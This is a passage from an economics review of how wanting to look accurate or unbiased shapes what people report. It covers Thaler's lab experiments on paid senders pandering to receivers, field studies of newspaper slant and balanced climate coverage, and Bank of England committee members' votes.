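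3. The receiver rated the chance that the message was truthful, and earned more for accurate ratings.

One group of senders earned points equal to the receiver's rating of how likely their message was to be true, so a 70% rating earned 70 points. Thaler drew only ten names for bonuses. If a sender's name was drawn, having more points gave her a better chance of getting $100 instead of $10. A comparison group earned nothing from the ratings. Receivers knew which group their sender was in, and everyone had practised both roles beforehand.

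Senders saw the receiver's stated belief and, in some rounds, the receiver's party. This makes it possible to distinguish pandering to beliefs from pandering to party. A sender who wants to look accurate to a Bayesian should care about what the receiver believes. If she treats a Democrat and a Republican differently when both have stated the same belief, she must think party affects trust in some other way.

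Paying senders for seeming truthful made them send false messages 7.3 percentage points more often than unpaid senders, an increase of 34%. Before running the experiment, Thaler had registered the prediction that this payment would make senders less truthful. The increase was 10.7 points when the receiver's party would prefer the false answer. About 43% of unpaid senders never sent a false message, compared with 21% of paid ones.

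Paid senders pandered to both the receiver's belief and the receiver's party. When receivers stated the same belief, senders sent false messages 7.1 percentage points more often to those whose party favoured the false answer than to those whose party favoured the true one. Belief had a larger effect, with false messages about 25 percentage points more common when the receiver was certain of the falsehood than when the receiver was certain of the truth. Knowing the receiver's party therefore had roughly the same effect as a 29-point change in belief.

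Unpaid senders did not respond significantly to the receiver's party, but about 21% of their messages were still false. Some of these were probably careless mistakes. Others seem to have been partisan, because unpaid senders sent false messages more often when the truth was awkward for their own party. Paid senders showed no clear sign of favouring their own party, although the estimate is imprecise. An audience that worried only about political agendas might consider paid senders an improvement, even though they gave it worse information.

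### Why receivers did not discount the messages

Receivers rated messages from paid and unpaid senders almost identically, with a difference of 0.3 points. They knew about the payment and had been senders themselves in the practice round, but they didn't allow for the payment's effect. They did take party into account, rating political messages from members of their own party 6 points more likely to be true. Senders were in fact 5 points more honest with members of their own party.

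Receivers trusted senders too little overall, but they also failed to notice that payment made senders less reliable. On political topics, they rated messages from paid senders about 55% likely to be true on average, while about 70% of the messages those senders chose were true.

Senders misjudged receivers too. They predicted that receivers with no initial view would rate a message 30 points higher if it suited their party. The actual gap was about 11 points, and part of it arose because receivers already thought the answers their party preferred were more likely. Thaler concludes that senders would have done better to pay more attention to receivers' beliefs and less to their politics, so some of the false messages didn't benefit even the people who sent them.

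Thaler's model shows how mistaken expectations could produce this pattern. The sender gets a benefit τ from telling the truth and a benefit γ multiplied by the receiver's rating. If the receiver expects honesty, he rates a welcome message as certainly true. He rates an unwelcome one at 1 − λ/2, where λ measures how much he favours good news. A sender with unwelcome news can therefore get τ + γ(1 − λ/2) by telling the truth or γ by lying, and she tells the truth as long as

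τ ≥ γλ/2

With no motivated reasoning, λ is zero and an honest equilibrium always exists, even if the receiver starts out with a strong belief. (If the sender cares enough about her rating, there are also equilibria in which she sends the same message whatever the truth, so pandering to beliefs does not by itself contradict the model.)

Senders behaved as if λ were 0.30, but receivers' ratings implied a value of about 0.11. At 0.30, a sender stops being honest once her rating matters more than 6.7 times as much to her as telling the truth, whereas at about 0.11 the threshold is 17.5. If the relative weight she puts on her rating is between these thresholds, a receiver who knows that he is only slightly biased expects honest messages, while the sender thinks he is much more biased and always sends him good news. He would then not realise that payment had changed her behaviour.

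In a third group of senders, receivers judged which of two senders had been more truthful over the whole experiment, and that sender earned more. This reward had no significant effect on how often senders told the truth, and the receiver's party played a smaller part in their choices. The estimates are too noisy to show that judging a whole record prevents pandering, but they suggest that rewarding each message separately is riskier.

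### Removing suspicion of the sender

A receiver could prefer good news for a reason closer to Morris's model. Suppose a Republican receiver thinks the two possible answers to a question are equally likely. He also thinks that 80% of senders are honest and that the other 20% always send the message Republicans dislike. Any message he likes must then come from an honest sender, so he should be certain it is true. A message he dislikes has only an 83% chance of being true (0.5/0.6). He would rate good news 17 points higher without any motivated reasoning, and a sender who understood this would have a reason to send good news.

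Thaler acknowledges that the messaging experiment can't rule this out, so he designed another one to do so. He first gave 50 receivers a version of the task from *The Fake News Effect*. Each saw two messages from a computer, one true and one false, and said which was more likely to be true or that they were equally likely. A Bayesian would always call them equally likely. Receivers did so 32% of the time, chose the message that suited their party 38% of the time, and chose the other message 29%.

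Thaler then asked 500 other people to act as senders. Each learned the correct answer and the receiver's guess, then picked one of the computer's two messages. Senders in the paid group earned more if the receiver had already judged that message to be true. The receiver never heard from a sender, so he had nobody to suspect of political bias.

The results were similar, and the table lists them in percentage points. Thaler reports the overall effect of payment as 8.5 points in the introduction and 7.8 in the regression table.

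| Change in the share of false messages | Messages to a receiver | Bets on a computer's message |
|---|---|---|
| Paying senders by ratings, all questions | +7.3 | +7.8 to +8.5 |
| Paying senders by ratings, where the receiver's party favoured the false answer | +10.7 | +16.7 |
| Receiver's party favours the false answer instead of the true one, paid senders | +7.1 | +14.5 |
| The same comparison, unpaid senders | No significant effect | No significant effect |

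The betting experiment shows that senders will choose falsehoods simply because they expect receivers to believe what suits their own party. Suspicion of senders may still have played a part in the messaging experiment. The effects in the two columns are hard to compare, because a false choice in the betting experiment deceived nobody. People who dislike lying had less reason to avoid a false choice there, which may be why the receiver's party had twice as large an effect in that experiment.

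Thaler also let senders give up a small part of their expected payment to be certain of learning the receiver's party. Between 56% and 63% accepted on each political question, compared with fewer than half on each neutral one. Learning the party made paid senders less truthful: when Thaler revealed it at random, they chose false messages 6.5 percentage points more often than when he withheld it. In rounds where everyone could take the party into account, senders who had been willing to pay for the information chose false messages 41% of the time, compared with 30% for the rest, though this gap might only mean that less honest people want the information more.

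Wanting to be believed can lead people to tell the truth. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don’t People Lie More*, asked senders to record true and false video messages about news events. When senders had to persuade receivers, most told the truth, even if they had an incentive to lie. They wrongly thought the truth would be more believable. When they did not have to persuade anyone, most followed the incentive.

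The two sets of findings are consistent if senders say whatever they expect the audience to believe. Recording a convincing lie on video may seem difficult, whereas Thaler's senders only had to choose between two ready-made sentences and often knew the receiver's politics. Senders misjudged the audience in both cases, but the mistake encouraged honesty in the video experiment and falsehood in Thaler's.

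### Experiments closer to Morris's problem

Thaler rewarded senders for seeming truthful, which is different from seeming unbiased. His senders knew the correct answer, so receivers had no reason to doubt their competence, but none of them had a known agenda that an honest sender might want to disown. Meloso and colleagues' experiment on herding also left motives out. A test of Morris's argument would have to change the direction of the suspected bias while keeping the receiver's beliefs and party the same. For instance, if some senders were known to flatter the receiver's party, an honest sender worried about her reputation should move away from that party's view, while motivated reasoning would still pull her toward it.

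Grosskopf and Sarin, in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?* (2010), studied a problem closer to that of the mechanic who avoids replacing engines. In their laboratory game, one participant played many rounds with changing partners, and the researchers varied whether new partners could see his past choices. They designed the game so that a visible record could either help or harm him. It seldom harmed him, and it helped less than theory predicts. When participants had to choose between their reputation and the other person's interests, they usually chose the other person's interests.

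This fits the version of the theory in which enough incorruptible mechanics keep the market from collapsing. Thaler's results also suggest that such people are fairly common, since a fifth of his paid senders never sent a false message. But senders in his experiment could gain only a slightly better chance of a bonus by lying, and an adviser whose career is at stake may behave differently.

Braghieri's *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2024) examines the kind of speech that Loury and Morris had in mind. Braghieri compared what college students said in private and in public about sensitive social and political subjects. Concern for how others would see them led students to express different views in public, which made their public statements less informative about what they thought. Listeners only partly allowed for this.

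The students described their own attitudes, whereas Morris's adviser reports evidence about a question that someone else must decide. A student might also have conformed to be liked, without fearing that anyone would draw a conclusion about her motives. The experiment therefore supports Morris's claim that concern for reputation destroys information, but is weaker evidence about why this happens.

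Morris assumes that the policy maker understands the adviser's incentives, but Braghieri's listeners corrected too little, and Thaler's receivers did not correct at all for the effect of payment. In Morris's worked case, 80% of advisers are unbiased and their signals are right 75% of the time. If half of the unbiased advisers with a signal of 1 reported 0 instead, the policy maker would hear 1 only 40% of the time. A policy maker who still expected them to be honest would choose 0.667 after hearing 1 and 0.25 after hearing 0, so his average action would be 0.42 when it should be 0.5. If state 1 means that a policy is ill-conceived, he would leave too much of it in place.

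## Field data: whether news outlets slant toward their audiences

Thaler could count his senders' lies because he had told them the right answers. Researchers studying real news outlets rarely know what an outlet knew, so they have to infer slant from what it published. They also have to work out what caused the slant. A newspaper in a conservative town may sound conservative because it wants to look accurate to readers with conservative beliefs, because those readers enjoy reading views they agree with, or because its local journalists share the town's views.

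### Coverage that fits the audience

Gentzkow and Shapiro supported their 2006 model of news outlets with several kinds of evidence, starting with coverage of the firefight in Samarra. The New York Times account fell between those of Fox News and Al Jazeera. It led with American commanders' claim to have killed as many as 54 insurgents, then added that Iraqis disputed the number. The three accounts differ as one would expect from the outlets' audiences, but this is one hand-picked story, and any of the three explanations would fit it.

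In 2002, the Pew Research Center asked Americans how much they could believe of what various news organisations said. Nearly 30% of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News said, compared with under 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20% of conservatives and over 35% of liberals. These answers fit the model's assumption that people judge an outlet's accuracy partly by their own beliefs, but they would look much the same if people simply gave high ratings to outlets they enjoyed. They also don't show why the outlets differed.

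Newspaper endorsements in the 2000 presidential election varied with local politics. George W. Bush won almost 60% of the two-party vote in the poorest quarter of states and just over 40% in the richest quarter. Of the newspapers that endorsed either main candidate, almost 90% in the poorest states chose Bush, compared with under 55% in the richest. Gentzkow and Shapiro say their comparison is not conclusive. Statewide figures don't show differences between towns, and the owner or editor may have chosen the candidate. Endorsements are also a poor test of whether papers slant in order to look accurate, because an endorsement is an opinion, and later events can't prove it false as they can a news report.

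An older example is more informative about journalists. In 1938 Jessie Daniel Ames wrote that southern newspaper editors all privately opposed mob violence, yet their editorials almost universally condoned lynching. She attributed this to the papers' dependence on local goodwill for revenue. If she was right about the editors' private views, they were not just printing what they believed. But a reader who cancelled his subscription over an editorial against lynching would hardly have been judging the paper's accuracy. He might have disliked being contradicted, or decided that the editor was disloyal to the community, which is closer to Loury's account of self-censorship.

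### Turning partisan phrases into a slant index

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant*, compared the political language of members of Congress with that of 433 American daily newspapers, which accounted for 74% of the country's daily circulation. In 2005, Republicans in Congress called the federal tax on dead people's assets the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while in the more conservative Washington Times the ratio was only 1.3.

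To find such phrases automatically, the researchers counted every two- and three-word phrase in that year's record of congressional debates. They dropped phrases that newspapers used very rarely or very often. Of the rest, they kept the 1,000 that most clearly distinguished the parties on a chi-squared test, which measures how far the parties' use of a phrase differs from what chance would produce. A simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would have favoured phrases that one Republican had said once and no Democrat had said.

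They then estimated how the use of each phrase varies with the politics of a member's constituency, measured by Bush's share of its vote in 2004. For phrase p, this gives a starting level a and a slope b. A newspaper's index is the Bush share that best fits its own use of the phrases, f:

slant index = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

The sums run over all 1,000 phrases, but suppose the index used only two. In a constituency that gave Bush 40% of its vote, "death tax" makes up 4% of a member's partisan phrases and "estate tax" 6%. In one that gave him 60%, the figures are reversed. If a newspaper's shares are 5% for "death tax" and 7% for "estate tax", its use of "death tax" matches a constituency where Bush won 50%, and its use of "estate tax" matches one where he won 30%. The index gives more weight to phrases whose use varies more with constituents' politics. These two vary equally, so the newspaper's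 index is the average, 40%.

The index is noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, its correlation with their constituencies' politics was 0.61, which implies that about 63% of the variation is noise. Among newspapers, its correlation with ratings by users of a media website was 0.40. The searches were meant to cover only news that each paper produced itself, but in a check on seven phrases, about 71% of the results met that description, and most of the rest were opinion or possibly opinion.

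The index also can't show whether a newspaper misreported its evidence, which is what slant means in the theoretical models, because it only compares newspapers with one another. It sometimes reflects a paper's subject matter. The researchers excluded the Chicago Defender, an African American newspaper, because its index was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Many of the partisan phrases in the paper were "African American", which Democrats in Congress used much more than Republicans did.

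### Readers, owners and journalists

For 290 of the papers, Gentzkow and Shapiro also had circulation figures by zip code. They measured each zip code's politics by the share of its political donations that went to Republicans, because voting figures were not available for areas that small. In their model, a household's benefit from a paper falls with the square of the distance between the paper's slant and the slant the household prefers. Conservative papers should therefore sell relatively better in Republican zip codes, even within one city, and they did. The comparison was between zip codes in the same paper's market, so a paper's overall quality or popularity could not produce this result.

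The researchers used these estimates to calculate which slant would sell the most copies of each paper. This slant averaged 0.460, which corresponds to a constituency where Bush won 46% of the vote. The papers' actual slant averaged 0.473. A paper that moved one standard deviation from its most profitable slant would lose about 18% of its variable profit, although the standard error is 10 percentage points.

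Newspapers adjusted to their markets. The index was about 1.5 points higher where Bush's share of the vote was 10 percentage points higher. Local politics explained nearly 20% of the differences in the index between papers. If 63% of those differences are noise, as the figures for Congress suggest, local politics would explain about half of the real ones. Newspapers might also have shaped their readers' politics, so the researchers made a second estimate using only the part of local politics that past church attendance predicts. They got a similar result, and newspapers are unlikely to have much effect on church attendance.

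Owners seemed to matter much less. Papers with the same owner had similar slants (a correlation of 0.29), mainly because chains tend to buy papers in the same regions. After the researchers allowed for state and local politics, the correlation fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant. Within states, owners accounted for about 4% of the variation in the index and readers' politics for 22%. Political donations by newspaper companies and their executives didn't predict slant either. An owner could still influence coverage of a particular subject. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a study that found papers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it.

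The researchers used stories from the papers' Washington bureaus to test whether journalists' own views caused the slant. Bureau staff mostly live in Washington, so if journalists shared the views of those around them and slanted their stories accordingly, the slant of bureau stories should have varied less from paper to paper. Instead, it matched the politics of readers back home about as closely as the slant of the papers' other news did. This is useful evidence, but many papers have no Washington bureau, and a paper could have staffed its bureau with people from home.

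Gentzkow and Shapiro also argue that letting journalists choose a paper's slant would be expensive. Reporters' and editors' salaries come to roughly 10% of a typical paper's variable profit, while a paper whose slant was one standard deviation away from what readers wanted would lose 18% of that profit. Hiring other journalists would be cheaper unless equally good ones cost 180% more, which is unlikely in a profession whose members often move between states. The argument depends on the 18% estimate, which is imprecise, but even half that loss would be expensive.

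The study is good evidence that papers respond to readers, and some evidence that local journalists' views are not the main cause of slant. It can't show why readers prefer papers that share their politics. A Republican may buy the more conservative of two papers because he enjoys it or because he thinks it more accurate, and the circulation figures would be the same either way.

### Whether readers want accuracy or agreement

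Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, tried to separate these motives by changing what readers believed about an outlet. They used real articles from the Boston Herald, a newspaper most of their American participants had no firm opinion about. The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. One Herald article gave both figures, and another gave only the job losses. Each participant learned about one of these articles, chosen at random, and could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter of the Herald's main stories on economic policy.

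A second experiment concerned a Republican healthcare plan that would leave over 20 million more people uninsured but reduce the federal deficit by over $100 billion. One Herald article reported both effects, and another left out the deficit reduction. This omission favoured Democrats, whereas the one in the first experiment favoured Republicans. The two experiments had about 5,000 participants, all of whom had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020.

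| Voters | Figure left out | Change in perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | Subscribed after the balanced article | Change in subscriptions after the one-sided article (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Poverty (favours Republicans) | −0.90 | 18.1% | −8.6 |
| Biden | Deficit (favours Democrats) | −0.72 | 18.9% | −2.6 (not significant) |
| Trump | Poverty (favours Republicans) | −0.17 | 16.2% | +0.5 (not significant) |
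| Trump | Deficit (favours Democrats) | −0.54 | 19.1% | −5.2 |

Both groups thought the newsletter was less accurate after either omission, especially when the omission went against their own side. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts this sort of difference. The difference also makes the subscription results harder to compare, because readers who wanted only accuracy would still react more strongly to the omission they thought hurt accuracy more.

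A rough calculation can allow for this. If Biden voters wanted only accuracy, and their subscriptions fell in proportion to perceived accuracy, the 8.6-point drop in the first experiment implies a drop of about 6.9 points in the second. The actual drop was 2.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval allows for a drop of at most 6.4. For Trump voters, the same calculation implies that the omission favouring Republicans should have reduced subscriptions by only 1.6 points, which is well within the margin of error. The evidence that readers want agreement as well as accuracy therefore comes mainly from Biden voters. Even for them it is not conclusive, because the two experiments concerned different policies and the calculation ignores the uncertainty in the 8.6-point estimate.

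An omission in readers' favour did not significantly raise subscriptions in either group, as it should have if readers had wanted only agreement. Chopra and colleagues fitted a model to all these choices and estimated that accuracy had 41% of the weight in readers' decisions and agreement 59%, which is not significantly different from an even split. Among Biden voters without a college degree, agreement had nearly all the weight.

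These results suggest that an outlet has two reasons to lean toward its readers: they like it, and it damages the outlet's reputation for accuracy less than leaning against them would. The results don't suggest that an outlet would gain readers by leaving out inconvenient figures, at least when readers know what was left out, as the participants did. Readers of a real newspaper usually don't know, so they have to rely more on their prior beliefs to judge its accuracy.

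### Television stations with more rivals

To test their prediction that independent rivals reduce slant, Gentzkow and Shapiro looked at local television news during the 30 days before the 2000 election, using data on 74 stations in 58 large markets. They added up the seconds during which each station showed Bush and Al Gore speaking, and scored the imbalance as

(Bush's share of the two candidates' time − 1/2)²

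The score is 0 if the candidates get equal time and 0.25 if only one of them appears. Each additional station with local news in a market was associated with a score about 0.006 lower, a third of a standard deviation. A drop of that size would turn a split of 65% to 35% into one of about 63% to 37%. The association was still statistically significant, but barely, after controls for region, population and income.

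The score doesn't record which candidate got more time or which one local viewers preferred. A station that gave Gore most of the time in a Republican city would count as biased, even though it wasn't slanting toward its audience. Equal time doesn't guarantee accurate coverage either. Places with many stations may also have more politically mixed viewers, and in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a station with an evenly divided audience has no reason to slant even if it has no rivals. The finding fits their prediction about competition, but it is little help in telling whether stations were trying to look accurate, please viewers or express their journalists' views.

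A case from 2004 shows more directly how a rival can affect what an outlet reports. CBS had photographs of prisoners being abused at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, but held them back for two weeks at the request of America's most senior general. It broadcast them after learning that the journalist Seymour Hersh was working on the same story for the New Yorker. However, CBS had delayed because of pressure from the government, not because of its viewers' beliefs.

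### Reports that are soon proved right or wrong

The best way to separate the three explanations is to look at reports that will soon be verified, because only an outlet that cares about being found accurate should stop slanting when the truth is about to come out. Weather forecasts fit this prediction. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite studies in which it rained on about 20% of the days when forecasters had put the chance of rain at 20%. But the other two explanations don't predict slant here either, because people who have to act on a forecast want it to be accurate and forecasters have no local opinion to share.

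Football predictions are a sharper test. Local sportswriters, like their readers, may well be fans. Both of the other explanations would therefore lead a New York paper to favour New York teams, while a wish to look accurate would not. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated how often New York Times sports editors picked each team between 1994 and 2000, after allowing for the betting odds and which team was at home. The editors picked the Giants more often than the average team and the Jets less often, with no overall favouritism toward New York.

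A similar analysis found that six experts in the Boston Globe favoured the local team, the Patriots, somewhat more than the average team between 1983 and 1994. But the Patriots weren't their favourite, and the experts favoured several other teams about as much. This suggests at most a mild local loyalty.

The football evidence is the only part of the 2006 collection that counts against both rival explanations, but it is limited. The Times has readers all over the country, and some of them bet on games and want accurate predictions. More importantly, the researchers did not compare the predictions with coverage of sports questions that are never settled. The editors might have been just as even-handed about those, in which case verification would not explain their even-handedness. A better test would compare the same columnists' predictions with their opinions on matters such as whether a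 disputed refereeing decision was fair. If they favoured the home team only in those opinions, that would show local loyalty, and fear of being proved wrong would be the most likely reason it was absent from their predictions.

Financial analysts' earnings forecasts come closer to this, because the chance of exposing a bad forecast varies within a single subject. The economist Terence Lim found that analysts were more over-optimistic about small companies and those with volatile earnings, where it is harder to tell a biased forecast from an unlucky one. Other researchers found that the bias shrank as the earnings announcement approached. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest that analysts slant less when they are more likely to be caught. Lim's own explanation was that analysts flatter companies to get private information, which they need more when earnings are hard to predict. If so, the analysts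 would be slanting toward the companies they write about rather than the investors who read them.

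## Field data: reporters and officials who avoid the appearance of taking sides

A newspaper can misrepresent its evidence without slanting it toward its readers' views. In the 1990s, many American reports on climate change said that scientists were divided when nearly all of them agreed. These reports favoured neither side, but they told readers less than the reporters knew. Shapiro (2016), in *Special Interests and the Media*, attributes the practice to reporters' wish to look unbiased. In this paper, readers doubt the reporter's motives, whereas in Shapiro's earlier model of news outlets with Gentzkow, they doubt an outlet's accuracy.

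### A reporter who knows the facts

In the model, a voter must choose a policy and thinks two states of the world are equally likely. The evidence is either clear and settles the question, or mixed and doesn't help. The journalist knows which it is. Some journalists are "captured" and report only the side they favour, whatever the evidence, with half favouring each side. Honest journalists always report the evidence accurately. Strategic journalists have no agenda, but they earn more in future if readers think they are unlikely to be captured.

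Each side also has an interest group. When the evidence clearly goes against it, the group can pay for a counter-claim, for instance by funding research or finding a scientist with good credentials. The voter can't tell such a claim from a fact. Captured journalists never report both sides, so a two-sided report proves that a journalist isn't captured. A strategic journalist therefore reports both sides whenever she has material for both, and the interest group makes sure she has it.

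Suppose that 80 of every 100 journalists are strategic, 10 are honest and 10 are captured, and that the evidence is clear 80% of the time.

| Journalists | Report only the true side | Report only the false side | Report both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic, if interest groups make no claims | 64 | 0 | 16 |
| Strategic, if interest groups always make claims | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Honest | 8 | 0 | 2 |
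| Captured | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Without the interest groups, 82 journalists take a side and 77 of them are right. With the groups, only 18 take a side and 5 of those are wrong, while the voter learns nothing from the other 82. If squared error measures her loss, as in Morris's model, the news is worth about 94% less to her.

Later verification doesn't solve the problem. When the groups always make claims, five of the 13 journalists who report only the true side are captured. A strategic journalist who also reported only the true side would raise the voter's estimate of the chance that she is captured from 10% to 38%, even though events would prove her right. If she reported both sides, the estimate would fall to zero.

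An interest group pays for a claim only if the policy matters enough to it. When nearly all journalists are strategic, a two-sided report leaves the policy halfway between the extremes, while a one-sided report would have moved it all the way to the other side. The claim is therefore worth half of what the group has at stake. If it costs less than that, the group always pays, and the voter learns nothing from the journalist, even if the journalist is fully informed. Better science may not help the voter either, because over a range of costs the groups respond to clearer evidence by making claims more often, which cancels the benefit.

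This result fits Morris's expectation that advisers cluster in the middle when audiences suspect two opposite biases. More careful wording can only partly prevent this. In 1998 the Los Angeles Times reported that 1997 had been the warmest year of the century and added in a sub-heading that some people remained sceptical. Shapiro notes that it could have written that some retired scientists disputed the phenomenon, which would have been accurate and more informative, but a paper with an environmentalist agenda would have written the same thing. He proves that reports in the model can leave the voter with at most two different degrees of belief, even with an unlimited vocabulary and no interest groups.

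If the voter initially leans toward one state of the world, the interest group on that side is at least as active as its rival. When captured journalists are rare and claims are easy to make, she almost never gets a report that flatly contradicts her. The journalist is only trying to look neutral, but the result looks like pandering to her beliefs because lobbyists decide which truths get reported as having two sides.

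### Telling readers which way the reporter leans

Shapiro finds that a journalist can inform readers better if they know her politics. Readers who know she is a Republican won't suspect that an environmental group has captured her when she reports that climate change is real, so she can say so plainly. She still has a reason to report both sides when clear evidence favours her own party. Once her politics are known, she is like Morris's adviser, whose suspected bias has a known direction. Unlike him, she can avoid suspicion by reporting both sides, so she never has to assert something false, and readers can rely on a plain report that goes against her leaning.

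Many news organisations forbid journalists to disclose their politics. The New York Times told its staff not to wear campaign buttons, and warned that readers might take a bumper sticker on the family car for the journalist's own. In Shapiro's model, these rules make news less informative. Shapiro suggests that readers may see a journalist who is willing to declare her politics as more likely to be captured, which would explain the rules.

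He also considers rules that require broadcasters to present every side. If credible counter-claims are hard to produce, such a rule helps by making captured journalists include evidence they would have left out. If they are easy to produce, it makes even honest journalists report false claims. The BBC revised its guidelines in 2010, partly because of criticism of its science coverage, to say that minority views need not get the same weight as the prevailing consensus.

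The distortion comes specifically from the journalist's wish not to seem captured. In a version of the model where nobody suspects capture and she wants to look like the honest type, who always reports the evidence as it stands, she does so and the interest groups spend no money.

### What the newspapers printed

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 news articles on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Of the 340 that dealt with whether humans contribute to warming, 53% were balanced, giving roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute and the view that natural fluctuations could explain the warming. Another 35% gave both views but emphasised the human contribution, 6% presented only the human contribution, and 6% emphasised doubt about it. A later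 study cited by Shapiro found that 69% of American television reports on the subject from 1995 to 2004 were balanced.

In 1988 and 1989 most of the newspaper articles emphasised the human contribution to climate change. Balanced coverage became usual from 1990, as the issue grew more political and a small group of sceptics began to appear regularly in the news. This timing fits Shapiro's model, in which reporters need someone to supply the other side. Both papers describe a plan to recruit and train sceptical scientists for media work, which was leaked in 1998 from a group that met at the American Petroleum Institute. One of the plan's measures of success was the percentage of articles that raised questions about climate science.

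The count doesn't show what each reporter knew. Scientists' confidence grew over the period, so a balanced article from 1990 was less misleading than one from 2002. Boykoff and Boykoff also classed 78% of articles about how to respond to warming as balanced, and treated this as a bias too. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) objected that this confuses scientific findings with judgments about what to do, but accepted that coverage of the science had real problems.

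The practice has since become less common. In 2009–10, 34% of climate articles in the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal included a sceptical voice, according to a count that Shapiro cites, though an article can include a sceptic without giving him equal space. McAllister and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 by 17 sources in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and found that most of the articles represented the human contribution to climate change accurately. The counts cover different papers and use different measures, so they show the direction of the change better than its size. Planet Critical, introducing an interview with McAllister, reports that left-leaning and right-wing papers still differ, especially those Rupert Murdoch owns. That difference seems to come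 more from slanting coverage toward readers or owners than from wanting to seem neutral.

Shapiro's model doesn't readily explain the retreat, because stronger evidence alone need not make reporters write more plainly. It may have happened because sceptical claims became harder to present as credible, because readers became more certain which way each paper leans, or because editors changed their rules, as the BBC did.

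### What readers learned

If balanced coverage leaves readers uninformed, people who read newspapers should know little more about climate change than people who don't. In a 2006 survey of 1,500 Americans, 71% of daily newspaper readers said there was solid evidence that the earth was warming, compared with 68% of other respondents. The gap was not statistically significant overall or among Democrats, Republicans or independents. In a 2008 survey, by contrast, 61% of regular newspaper readers knew which party controlled the House of Representatives, compared with 43% of other respondents.

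The contrast is only suggestive, because the surveys asked for different things. One asked who controls the House, which is a matter of fact, and the other asked whether there is "solid evidence" of global warming, which calls for a judgement. People who never read a newspaper also had many other ways to hear about global warming. In a third survey, people who followed the news closely were 13 percentage points more likely to know which gas most scientists think raises temperatures, so they had evidently learned some climate science.

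Shapiro also compares countries.

| Share of | Germany | Italy | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who thought rising temperatures had a human cause (2010) | 60% | 57% | 38% | 36% |
| Newspaper climate articles mentioning sceptical scientists (2000–2010) | 2% | no figure | 17% | 24% |
| Journalists who thought objectivity meant fairly expressing each side's position (1990–92) | 21% | 28% | 31% | 40% |

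The pattern could arise because newspapers reflect the scepticism of their readers. Shapiro replies that the journalists were describing their views of objectivity in politics generally, in the early 1990s, and that the differences between countries probably predate the climate debate. This makes it less likely that public opinion on climate caused the reporting practices, but the four countries could differ in many other ways that explain the pattern. Shapiro calls the evidence only suggestive. He also concedes that a model in which voters learn nothing is too extreme, since Americans did eventually accept that smoking causes cancer.

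### Other reasons for giving both sides

Reporters may quote both sides because they can't tell which is right. Boykoff and Boykoff cite the view that balance is a substitute for checking claims, because even a trained science writer has neither the time nor the expertise to check them. This is probably true of many subjects, but it fits journalists who specialise in climate badly. Michael Brüggemann and Sven Engesser surveyed climate journalists in five countries and found that only 14% thought sceptics had important alternative viewpoints, yet more than a third thought sceptics should get equal treatment. Some of these journalists evidently favoured a balance they did not think the evidence justified.

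The survey doesn't show why reporters give both sides. Doing so is a professional norm, and a reporter might follow it without thinking about how she looks to readers. Shapiro argues that the norm grew out of concern for reputation, because journalists in the 1920s adopted objectivity partly to distinguish themselves from publicists. Laboratory evidence also suggests that readers find a news organisation more credible when an article reports both sides of a controversy. Even so, reporters today may follow the norm for other reasons.

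Fear of complaints would produce similar articles. An editor who was confident that readers trusted her might still include a sceptic to avoid complaints from an organised group. Shapiro also considers whether reporters quote sceptics because controversy is entertaining or because quoting people keeps them available as sources. He doubts both explanations, since a line about sceptics does little to enliven a report on temperatures, and many prominent sceptics were not working climate scientists and had few scoops to offer.

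Disclosure could help separate these motives. If readers know a reporter's leaning, she gains nothing for her reputation by adding a second side to a story that already goes against it. She should therefore leave it out if she cares only about looking unbiased, but still include it if she is following a norm or avoiding complaints. Shapiro's closest evidence is a comparison of German and American reporters. German coverage is less balanced, and German reporters are several times more likely to write opinion pieces as well, so their readers may know their politics better. Different norms in the two countries could also explain the difference in coverage.

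### Interest-rate setters who want to look tough

Officials can have the same concern for their reputation. The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee set British interest rates by vote, and each member's vote is public. When a new member joins, the public doesn't know how much inflation she would tolerate for the sake of output. If it thinks she is tolerant, it expects higher inflation, which makes policy harder to conduct. She can counter this by voting for higher rates than she would otherwise choose.

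In *First Impressions Matter*, Hansen and McMahon (2016) tested this idea on 1,246 votes from 142 meetings between 1997 and 2009, treating each meeting as a choice between two interest rates. Members were 9.2 percentage points less likely to vote for the higher rate after their first 18 meetings than during them, allowing for differences between members and between meetings.

This drop could have occurred because members became better at reading the economy, rather than because newcomers were acting tough. Hansen and McMahon therefore estimated separately how accurate a member's private information was and how much evidence of inflationary conditions she needed before voting for the higher rate. They used a survey of City institutions and the prices of interest-rate futures to allow for what markets already expected. On average, newcomers voted for the higher rate once the probability of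 inflationary conditions passed 47%, while experienced members waited until it passed 76%. The accuracy of members' information hardly changed with experience.

The theory also predicts that members who are more tolerant of inflation will change more, because they gain more by hiding that tolerance. Hansen and McMahon split members into two groups by how often they voted for the higher rate, using either their later votes alone or all their votes. The table converts the estimated odds into probabilities.

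| Group | Probability needed as a newcomer | Probability needed later |
|---|---|---|
| Less tolerant, judged by later votes | 25% | 61% |
| More tolerant, judged by later votes | 60% | 92% |
| Less tolerant, judged by all votes | 23% | 40% |
| More tolerant, judged by all votes | 71% | 95% |

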